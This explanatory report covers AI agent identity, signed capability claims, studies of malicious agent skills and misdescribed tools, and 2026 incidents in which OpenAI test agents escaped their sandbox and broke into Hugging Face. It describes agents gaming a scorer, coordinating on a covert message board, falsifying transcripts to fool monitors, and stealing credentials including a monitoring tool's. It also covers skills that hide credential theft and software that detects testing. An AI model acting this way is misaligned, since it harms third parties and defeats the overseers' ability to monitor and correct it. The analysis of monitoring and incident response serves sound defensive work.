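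If the firm ordered a box of hinges, the delivery address would identify it, and the name on the card might too. To stay anonymous, the firm would need a parcel locker and a one-off card number. Selective disclosure is more useful when nothing has to be delivered, such as when the supervisor's agent has to prove that an adult sent it without revealing who.

An investigator who starts with the supplier's records would get only as far as the identity provider. The provider could name the firm if it had kept a list of the credentials it issued. If the system used zero-knowledge proofs, perhaps nobody could identify the firm unless the designers had given some trusted party a way to do so, and critics would reasonably ask who else might use that method.

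### Free certificates and outside custody

The worry about approved deployers is more about who may take part than what they reveal, so it has a different remedy. Chan and colleagues would like open-source tools and free certificates, modelled on Let's Encrypt, so that people could add a valid identifier to an agent they run themselves. The joinery firm could then leave its platform and still sign its orders. This would need funding, and shops would have to accept the certificates. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain, so a fraudster could get a certificate as easily as the firm could, and a cautious shop might go back to accepting only agents from well-known deployers.

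Free certificates could even make privacy worse. A large platform can sign millions of customers' requests with one key, so its signature reveals little about any one customer. If the supervisor ran her own agent and signed with a key from her own domain, every site would see the same identifier, and it would be linked to her. Investigators could more easily trace her agent to its domain, but they would have to rely on whatever logs she had kept, whereas a platform might have kept a complete set.

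A related question is who should hold the records. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract from OpenAI, Tetali disputes that safety requires broad access to users' data. He proposes encryption, confidential computing (which protects data while a machine is processing it) and remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of what software it is running. The new arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are based on similar ideas, with software checking for misuse while the customer keeps the readable data.

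This works well when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen its password, but badly when the customer is the suspect, because the suspect then receives the alert and controls the evidence. Either company could still suspend the account, but it sees so little that it would have trouble telling an attack from a false alarm unless the customer chose to share the record.

An independent custodian would remove that conflict of interest. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. A trust that held the logs of many platforms would attract thieves and governments, so it could encrypt each log and split the key among the platform, the trust and an adjudicator, with any two able to open it. An investigator would still have to request the log before it was deleted. If the platform and the trust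 both deleted records after 30 days, the hinge log of 2 October would last until 1 November. The joinery firm received its box on 20 October, so it would have 12 days to notice the wrong size, complain and get the log opened.

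## Whether a declared capability or safety property can be believed

Agent records reduce privacy, which is harder to justify if the records are wrong. Most descriptions of agents come from someone with a product to sell. The company that runs an agent writes its A2A Agent Card and usually its registry entry too. Suppose the hinge platform's entry reads, "Buys workshop supplies accurately and never exceeds its budget." The platform can sign this sentence, and buyers may think the valid signature means someone has checked it.

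### Four claims behind one entry

Such an entry depends on four separate claims. People often confuse them, although the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | In the hinge example | What can support it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| This key belongs to this operator | The platform controls the key that signed the entry | A certificate, a check on the domain, a company register | Whether someone has stolen the key |
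| This software is the version named | The platform is running configuration 14 | Hashes of the files, an attestation from the hardware | Any part that runs on another company's machines |
| This version was tested with this result | Configuration 14 got 294 of 300 practice orders right | A tester's signed report, an auditor who repeats the test | Whether the test was a good one |
| The running agent will behave as tested | The joinery firm's next order will be right | Test results and past orders, but only as grounds for a forecast | The next order |

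The evidence about the key is as good as it is for any secure website. It is harder to establish which version is running, because the platform could publish the hash of one program and run another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) says it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of this. Running the program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, lets a buyer check. The processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The buyer can then compare that hash with the published one.

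Allen and colleagues distinguish this kind of proof from proof that data is correct. A trusted computer can show that a named program produced a certain output and fetched its data from a certain website. It can't show that the website was right, so a program that accurately copies New York's weather from a website may be repeating the site's mistake. For the hinge order, such a system could prove that the listing came from the search company, but not that the £860 price applied to both sizes. The attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. The platform's hardware can attest to the scaffolding, but the model runs on the model company's servers, which would need their own attestation.

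An outside auditor who signs a test result can offer more assurance than the platform can alone, by confirming which version was tested and repeating some of the test. Repeating it is worthwhile because tests of tool use can be unreliable. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites research on several such tests in which the evaluators disagreed with human judges 18.5% of the time, and repeated runs of one setup gave scores 18.9 points apart.

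The last claim is still a prediction after the tester signs it, because the joinery firm's next order hasn't happened yet. Suppose none of the 300 practice orders went over budget. An agent that goes over budget on 1 order in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.99 to the power of 300), so the test can't rule out a failure rate of just under 1%. On a platform that handles 200,000 orders a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 orders over budget each day.

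Even that calculation assumes that the practice orders were a fair sample of real ones. If every practice listing gave a single size, the test wouldn't cover listings that offer two. A dishonest developer can also write a program that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalSkills* that a test run misses any behaviour it doesn't trigger, and that some harmful programs can recognise a test environment.

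### What 173,473 registrations contain

The largest body of evidence on self-written entries comes from ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries where anyone can list an agent or rate someone else's. Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains, from the system's launch on each in late January or early February 2026 until 13 May. They also downloaded the files the entries pointed to, recorded the transaction fees, and traced payments made to agents through x402, a standard for paying as part of a web request.

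| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries with no link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
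| Rated agents left with no feedback once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 entries, or 7%, gave buyers a service to contact. A developer may honestly leave an entry empty to reserve an identity before the agent is ready. But owners who filled in an empty entry nearly always did so within a day, so most of the rest will probably stay empty. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the registered agents. Across the three blockchains, 98,702 agents had a usable description, but there were only 14,530 different texts among them.

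Since no validation registry was operating, feedback was the only evidence the system had of how well an agent performed. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for trusting an average score, and the ERC-8004 scores failed all of them. The ratings have to measure the same thing, no single reviewer should be able to move the score at will, each rating has to come from a real transaction, and faking a score has to cost more than it earns.

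Reviewers used the tag "review" for both a scale of 0 to 5 and a scale of 0 to 100, and some ratings were not opinions at all but an agent's revenue in dollars. The rules also allow a rating to be almost any number, which makes an average very easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

changes the mean to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

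A limit of 100 on each rating would help, but not much. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise the mean to t would then be

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

rounded up. A hinge supplier whose sales agent had six ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with six perfect ratings. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, this would cost less than two cents. The median agent in the study needed only one perfect rating to reach 90. Such sums are small even beside the little money these agents earn. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, about 259 times the cost of one rating.

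Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by opening another account. To find such reviewers, Xiong and colleagues grouped accounts that had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source suggests that accounts have the same owner but doesn't prove it, because two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. In the largest groups, however, the accounts also gave long lists of agents the same scores under the same tags, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

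ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging every rating and leaves the filtering of ratings to outside services, which had barely begun to appear. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task, limiting each reviewer's influence and using a median instead of a mean. Their results show that a registration is evidence of little more than control of a blockchain account, and that the scores add almost no further evidence. An excellent agent could still have worthless reviews, so the results don't show that the listed agents are bad.

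### Misdescribed tools and malicious skills

An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions and normally can't see their code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python MCP servers, the programs that make tools available through MCP. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

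Their software collected each tool's code and asked a language model whether the description matched it. It then asked separately whether the two conflicted, because models tend to favour the answer that a question suggests. If the two answers were inconsistent, a further prompt decided between them. The software flagged 1,907 tools, 9.9% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. In about a quarter of cases, the code had a side effect that the description left out, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all.

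Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the results by hand, half of which the software had flagged, and found eight false alarms and five misses. If those rates held for the whole collection, the software wrongly flagged about 76 tools and missed about 380, so the true number of mismatched tools would be closer to 2,200. Many of these mismatches may be accidental, since a developer can change the code and forget to update the description.

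Agent skills carry more risk because they run on the user's machine. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%, and estimate that the true figure is between 23% and 30%. Their definition of a vulnerability is broad, covering deliberate password theft but also careless code and failure to specify which version of another program to use. They put 5.2% of the skills in their most severe category, where they said the patterns strongly suggest malicious intent.

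A later study with a stricter test found far fewer malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, gathered 98,380 skills in January 2026 from the same two marketplaces. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The researchers ran each of these in a sealed environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and watched where the data went. They reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. This is a minimum, since they never ran the other 94,093 skills and would have missed a script that waited longer than the 60-second limit to act. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

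Wang and colleagues searched a larger collection of 150,108 skills from seven registries. Their software flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. The registries had not yet responded to the reports. Such skills are hard to spot because a theft can be split across files that don't reveal it individually. In one example, the instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file adds the user's cloud password to the report, and a script uploads it.

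| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 MCP tools | Descriptions that don't match the code | 1,907 (9.9%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | At least one vulnerability, deliberate or not | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by manual review | 157 (0.16%) |
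| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills | Malicious skills, confirmed by manual review | 400 (0.27%) |

These percentages measure different things. A quarter of skills may be vulnerable without a quarter being malicious, and the 0.16% figure is not a buyer's total risk of harm, because careless code can also leak a password.

The malicious entries come from relatively few people. One actor who impersonated well-known brands produced 54.1% of the 157 confirmed cases. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced 703 malicious skills on ClawHub, a large registry, to 50 accounts. A registry might therefore achieve more by checking publishers than by scanning each skill, though a banned publisher can open a new account. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills in an older copy of ClawHub, found that bad actors republish the same skill under new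 names.

### Testing before listing, and signed capabilities

TessIndex, the identity system that Goenka, Pathak and Asthana propose, would test an agent before giving it verified status. The developer declares a capability, with its input and output formats, its limits and some representative tasks, and chooses a rule from a shared library for checking it. The agent performs a sample task inside a trusted execution environment. The system checks the output against the rule, and a group of computers confirms both the result and the hardware's attestation before the system registers the agent as verified.

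This connects a test result to a particular run of particular software. It should catch many of the overclaims that Shi and colleagues found, because a tool that can't search cloud storage will fail a task that requires it. The test would miss hidden side effects unless the rule covered them. The developer has considerable control over the test, since it supplies the representative tasks and chooses the rule. The hinge platform could choose a rule that checks the quantity and price but not the size, and its agent would pass with 400 hinges that don't fit.

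Goenka and colleagues describe a design but report no trial of it. A trial might run into practical trouble early, because most published MCP servers don't work as downloaded. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, the largest attempt to get them running used AI agents to repair them and ended with 37,288 working servers out of 64,611. A registry that required a test would have to reject many entries or spend a great deal on fixing other people's software.

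In InterSAGE, the system of signed records that Zou, Guo and colleagues propose, each skill or tool that an agent advertises would come with a signed credential from the skill's distributor or the tool's provider. The credential would name the agent that holds it, so another agent couldn't copy it. Before dealing with the purchasing agent, a supplier would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether it is current, and whether its permissions fit within the agent's overall limits. The agent's identity card would separately identify its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs, so an intruder who took over the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the original.

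Signed credentials would make brand impersonation harder, because the imitator couldn't produce the real company's signature. They would do little about the misdescribed tools. The developer of the weather tool that looked up exchange rates could have signed its description without noticing the mistake, and a thief can sign a malicious skill under his own name. A credential shows that someone vouches for a capability, so its value depends on who signed it. The evidence for InterSAGE is also thin, since Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave the detailed proofs for later.

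### When the model and a tool change

Suppose the platform runs its 300 practice orders on 5 October and publishes the results for configuration 14. On 12 October it moves the purchasing agent to a new model. On 19 October the search company starts putting sponsored listings first, but keeps calling its interface version 2.

| Entry | After the new model | After the search tool changes | Who has to notice |
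|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's key and domain | Stands | Stands | The platform, if someone steals the key |
| "Configuration 14" | Lapses, and the agent becomes configuration 15 | Should lapse, but no version number has changed | The platform for the model, the search company for its tool |
| 294 of 300 orders correct | Lapses | Lapses | The platform, which has to repeat the test |
| The sub-agent resists hidden instructions | Lapses, because the sub-agent uses the same model | Stands, because the sub-agent doesn't call the search tool | The platform |
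| No payment exceeds the limit | Stands if the payment connector enforces the limit, and lapses if the agent was relying on the model's judgement | The same | The platform |

The last row gives another reason to follow NIST's tenets and put limits outside the model. A limit in the payment connector still applies when the model changes, and the platform needs to retest it only when the connector or its settings change.

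Any buyer's software could detect the change of model automatically if the platform included a hash of its bill of materials in the signed test result. Replacing the model would produce a new bill with a different hash, which would show that the old result no longer applied. But the bill would not reflect the unannounced change to the search tool.

The platform could still detect a difference by running a few practice orders every day. If it ran 50 and the agent normally got 98% right, an alarm set for four or more failures would go off by chance about one day in 56. If the change to the search tool cut accuracy to 90%, the alarm would go off about three days in four. The platform would then know that something had changed, but not what. A smaller decline, or one that affected only an unusual kind of order, could go unnoticed for weeks.

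An expiry date is a cruder safeguard. TessIndex would require developers to renew their entries regularly and would mark an entry as expired or inactive if they didn't. If test results expired after 30 days and the agent changed on a random day in that period, the outdated result would remain for another 15 days on average. A shorter period would reduce this delay but increase the cost of testing.

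Researchers' measurements become outdated in the same way. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly treated skills as fixed objects, although developers keep changing them after publication. A skill that was harmless during the January scan could have become malicious with a March update.

### Why a false signed statement still has some use

Advocates of declarations can accept most of these findings and still want developers to publish and sign their claims, because a description gives other people something to check. Shi and colleagues tested 17,030 tools against their descriptions and found no mismatch in 89% of them, but they could not check the 2,170 tools that had no description. A buyer who relies on descriptions will usually be right about what a tool does, though not necessarily about whether it is safe.

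A signature also makes a false statement harder to disown. If the platform signs "294 of 300 practice orders correct, configuration 14, 5 October", it can't later claim it said something vaguer. An auditor who repeats the test and gets 220 has good reason to ask for the original records. Many legal systems let a buyer claim compensation after relying on a false statement of fact, and the signed entry would give the joinery firm proof of what the platform said.

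The threat deters an author only if others can find them and they have something to lose. The platform has 10,000 customers and a company name, so one exposed lie could cost it far more than £860. Someone who has opened a new account to publish a malicious skill, or paid a fraction of a cent to rate an agent, can sign many false statements and then abandon the account.

Even an identifiable author can mislead buyers without lying. On 20 October, the statement about configuration 14 would still be true, because the agent passed that test on 5 October. The platform would also need to sign a promise to withdraw the result whenever it learned that a listed component had changed. The joinery firm could then hold the platform to that promise if it left the old score on display for configuration 15.

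## Whether logs reveal harmful actions in time: the incidents of 2026

When an agent does something that nothing in its published tests suggested, the event log may be the best evidence of what happened. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and the dates in those cases show how quickly anyone read the logs and acted on them.

### Nine days to identify the intruder

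The best-documented case is the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

In its August technical report, OpenAI says none of its models has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a server that supplied them with software packages as a message board, found weaknesses in the server and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed, broke into the company's production systems and copied four private code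 repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. It cut the agents off on 13 July. When it disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July, it knew that a system of autonomous agents was responsible, but not which model they used or who ran them.

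OpenAI took longer to recognise its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intruder had affected any of its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July. On 19 July, an alert warned OpenAI of unusual account activity inside its research systems, but nobody yet connected it to the break-in. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

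When OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but linking it to Hugging Face required both companies' records. If the requests had been signed, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact a week earlier, although agents that had left their approved route to the internet might also have sent unsigned requests.

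Hugging Face responded quickly compared with the other cases of 2026, but the agents moved faster. They first obtained data from one of its servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. That afternoon they ran their first command there, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They kept working for about another 33 hours. To prevent most of the damage, someone would have had to read the signals and respond before Sunday morning. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

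### What investigators could reconstruct

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from logs on an outside machine the agents had used. According to the company's technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from these logs and matched them with its own platform's logs. The recovered actions start on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so the company could also see some of their preparations.

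Hugging Face first tried to analyse the events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours work that it says would usually take days.

OpenAI's records were far more detailed. The company let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine them at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers reassembled the entries, most of which were fragments of files, into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript records one agent's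 actions, their results and the model's written reasoning.

The researchers could usually trace a message to the agent that wrote it, and so work out which agents had led others. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's July announcement described agents trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their own tasks had no solution. Investigators could not have determined the motive from Hugging Face's server logs, because the same request could serve either purpose.

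| Question | What the records show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | A small number may be missing from the transcripts |
| What did they tell one another? | At least 95% of their messages through the package server, by OpenAI's estimate | Some agents also communicated through outside services |
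| What did each agent do? | A little over 90% of the activity on the board | Resets of the agents' machines erased parts of many transcripts |
| When did it act? | The approximate start and end of each run | The researchers had to estimate the time of each action, and had exact times for only 20 |
| Why did so many agents stop at about 01:30 on 12 July? | A large share stopped together | The researchers don't know the reason |

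Some transcripts were also partly false. The agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test did not, and some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications they found were small trials and easy to spot, and the preparations for them were still visible. But the software that searched for them missed at least one case, and a more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

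OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI meant different records. A hash chain would not have helped, because these entries were false when they were written. To expose a false entry, an investigator would need a second record from somewhere the agent couldn't reach, such as the machine that carried out the command.

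The volume of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300. The researchers therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The copies made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

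GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but could not rule them out. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that reviewed this episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

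### Three warnings before the break-in

The independent researchers could not examine whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but nearly all their transcripts came from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's response was outside their scope. The evidence on missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had reason to present its conduct favourably but still disclosed several failures.

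| Date | What OpenAI's people saw | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no action at the time | 46 |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 |
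| 5 July | An outage caused by the agents' traffic, then signs that they had taken control of the package server | Took the server offline, cancelled login details and blocked the known weakness | 6 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a similar judgement in its title.

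The response on 5 July shows why acting on an alert may not be enough. OpenAI's staff repaired the server within two days and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by 8 July the agents were on the internet again and had a new message board. The staff had treated the event as a break-in through a particular weakness and closed that one route, but the agents still had the motive and the habit of looking for others. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

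The first warning may have been the most valuable. Willison dates the start of the internal model's training to 11 June, 16 days after the events of 26 May. The model trained while the message board was available, and some of its training rewarded agents that succeeded by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. When OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run, it found that such probing had become more common as training went on. This evidence had been in the logs for weeks before anyone measured it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their makers did not intend) as of security. Better monitoring could have stopped the agents sooner, but the model would still have needed retraining.

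OpenAI was also slow to respond to the alert that finally led it to Hugging Face. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents in OpenAI's research systems read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A complete catalogue of running models and agents might have let OpenAI shut that version down six days earlier.

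### Cases that took months to come out

The wait was much longer in the other cases of 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. McMullen used this case to argue that governments should keep their own records.

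Those 84 days contain two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to recognise what the agent had done, depending on when in August it found out. The news then took another 10 to 40 days to reach the government. Faster monitoring would shorten only the first delay, because the second depends on how quickly a company decides to tell someone.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems in cases going back to April. In September, Google confirmed a case from May. For both disclosures, the table gives the time from the earliest known month to the public statement, but affected organisations may have heard privately before then.

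| Case | First access | When the company knew | When others learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed by 13 July and learned the source on 20 July | 2 days to notice, 9 to learn the source |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The government heard on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic | April, for the earliest case | By 30 July | The public heard on 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
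| Google | May | By September | The public heard in September | 93 to 152 days |

Hugging Face had the shortest wait because it had its own detection system and staff who could respond. The Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it. If OpenAI had kept the agent's log for only 30 days, it would have deleted the 18 June entry by 18 July, before anyone knew to look for it.

Close observation is much easier on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed 122 runs in its work on unsanctioned agent behaviour. A team can read that many records with some care but still miss rare behaviour. If agents did something harmful in 1 run out of 100, a set of 122 would have about a 71% chance of including at least one example. At 1 run in 1,000, the chance would be only about 11%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the ExploitGym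 tests alone, so it could expect to encounter behaviour that a study of 122 runs had missed.

### Useful evidence, slow decisions

People who think the logs worked can point to how much investigators learned from them. Hugging Face used them to measure its losses, and OpenAI used them to connect the intrusion to its own agents. The logs also revealed faults in the package server, which its maker could then repair, and login details at other services, whose owners OpenAI could then warn. They exposed the problem in training too, which could otherwise have carried over into later models.

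Critics reply that a safety control should prevent harm, and here the signals reached people who could have stopped the tests on 27 June. The discovery also depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems and came nearly a week after Hugging Face had ended the break-in on its systems. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI, the company might have taken much longer to look for a connection.

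The critics have the better case on prevention, but more detailed logging would not necessarily have helped. On 27 June the responders already knew about the message board and which test the agents came from, but they had no rule telling them to stop when agents did something so far outside their task. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI apparently did not know about the access for weeks, and better detection might have let it act in time. The records were useful afterwards in both cases, so the failures are a reason to change who reads logs and what those readers must do, not a reason to keep fewer logs.

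### Monitoring sequences of actions

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity. The monitoring had mainly covered agents that wrote code for OpenAI's own staff. The company now intends to cover all work in which a model can use tools, including training and tests.

Monitoring a sequence of actions can reveal a plan that no single action would. An agent might list the contents of a shared folder, save a file there, read a file from another agent and then try a password it found in that file. The first three steps could be ordinary work, but all four in that order suggest that agents are passing stolen passwords to one another.

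A monitor can also combine the activity of many agents. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents that were supposed to be isolated had posted 1,188 messages. A program could have detected this surge from the message count alone. The subjects of the messages would also have shown OpenAI that agents were going to the board when they were stuck, since 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 unsolved tasks, which made up 22% of the test.

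The new rules for staff may matter more than the software. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research teams within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these rules, staff would have stopped the agents by about 13:03 after the alert of 19 July, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. On 27 June, staff would have had to show that the alert was harmless before letting the test continue.

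OpenAI claims its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the message board and the unauthorised internet access began on 8 July. But OpenAI tuned the system after studying this incident, and a monitor usually does well on a case its designers already know. The report also gives no false alarm rate.

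The agents in the Hugging Face case were unusually easy to monitor in one respect. They worked hard to disguise their commands, but they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training may explain this openness. The company tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, so the models may have learned that nobody would score it.

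Investigators can't count on such openness in future. OpenAI has also found that reasoning records became less reliable for monitoring. A monitor that relies on a model writing down its plans will fail if the model stops doing so or writes down something else. Tool calls are better evidence, but the falsified transcripts show that the agent's own record of them can be wrong. A monitor would therefore also need records from the network and the machines involved.

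### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that happen while an organisation trains or tests agents. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an incident. According to ExecutiveGov, they draw on existing guidance for computer security incidents and on NIST's experience testing advanced models and their safeguards.

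The practices define a new category, the "SI control incident", which National Law Review describes as an event in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary security incident the computer system is the target. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an SI control incident. OpenAI's discoveries in May and June would probably have qualified as one or the other, and under the practices OpenAI would have treated them as more than a technical fault.

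The word "uninstructed" may be hard to apply. Under the practices, the result of a prompt injection isn't a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in after reading messages from other agents. Those messages came from neither the operator nor an outside attacker, so the incident should still count. In a less clear case, investigators could disagree about who had instructed whom.

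Several of the practices address weaknesses that were visible in July.

| Recommended practice | What happened in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Monitor the model, its scaffolding, the machines and the network | OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning concentrated on internal coding work, not on tests |
| Keep agents away from monitors and logs | Agents obtained login details for the security monitoring tool |
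| Keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of actions and reasoning | Transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and some contained false tool calls |
| Have people verify key facts, and cross-check with models from a different family | The independent researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part |
| Before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day |
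| Notify everyone whose systems the agents used, even if they were not the final target | OpenAI contacted the owners of other services as its review found the accounts its agents had used |

The practices also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with responders at an affected organisation. This would have helped Hugging Face, which had many of the agents' commands but not the full transcripts of their reasoning. The agencies ask organisations to voluntarily share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA after making any reports the law requires.

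Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". This is a little harsh, since notifying affected parties is one of the ten practices. But the guidance mainly addresses organisations that train and test agents. Because it is voluntary, an operator can delay a notice or never send one without violating it, and it gives victims no right to demand the logs.

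A legal deadline for reporting would solve part of the problem. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a personal data breach once it becomes aware of it. A similar rule for agents would have reduced the second delay in the Medicare case from at least 10 days to three. It would not have shortened the six weeks or more before OpenAI knew, and it might give operators a reason not to examine old logs closely. To prevent that, a law could also require them to search their records within a set time of any related incident.

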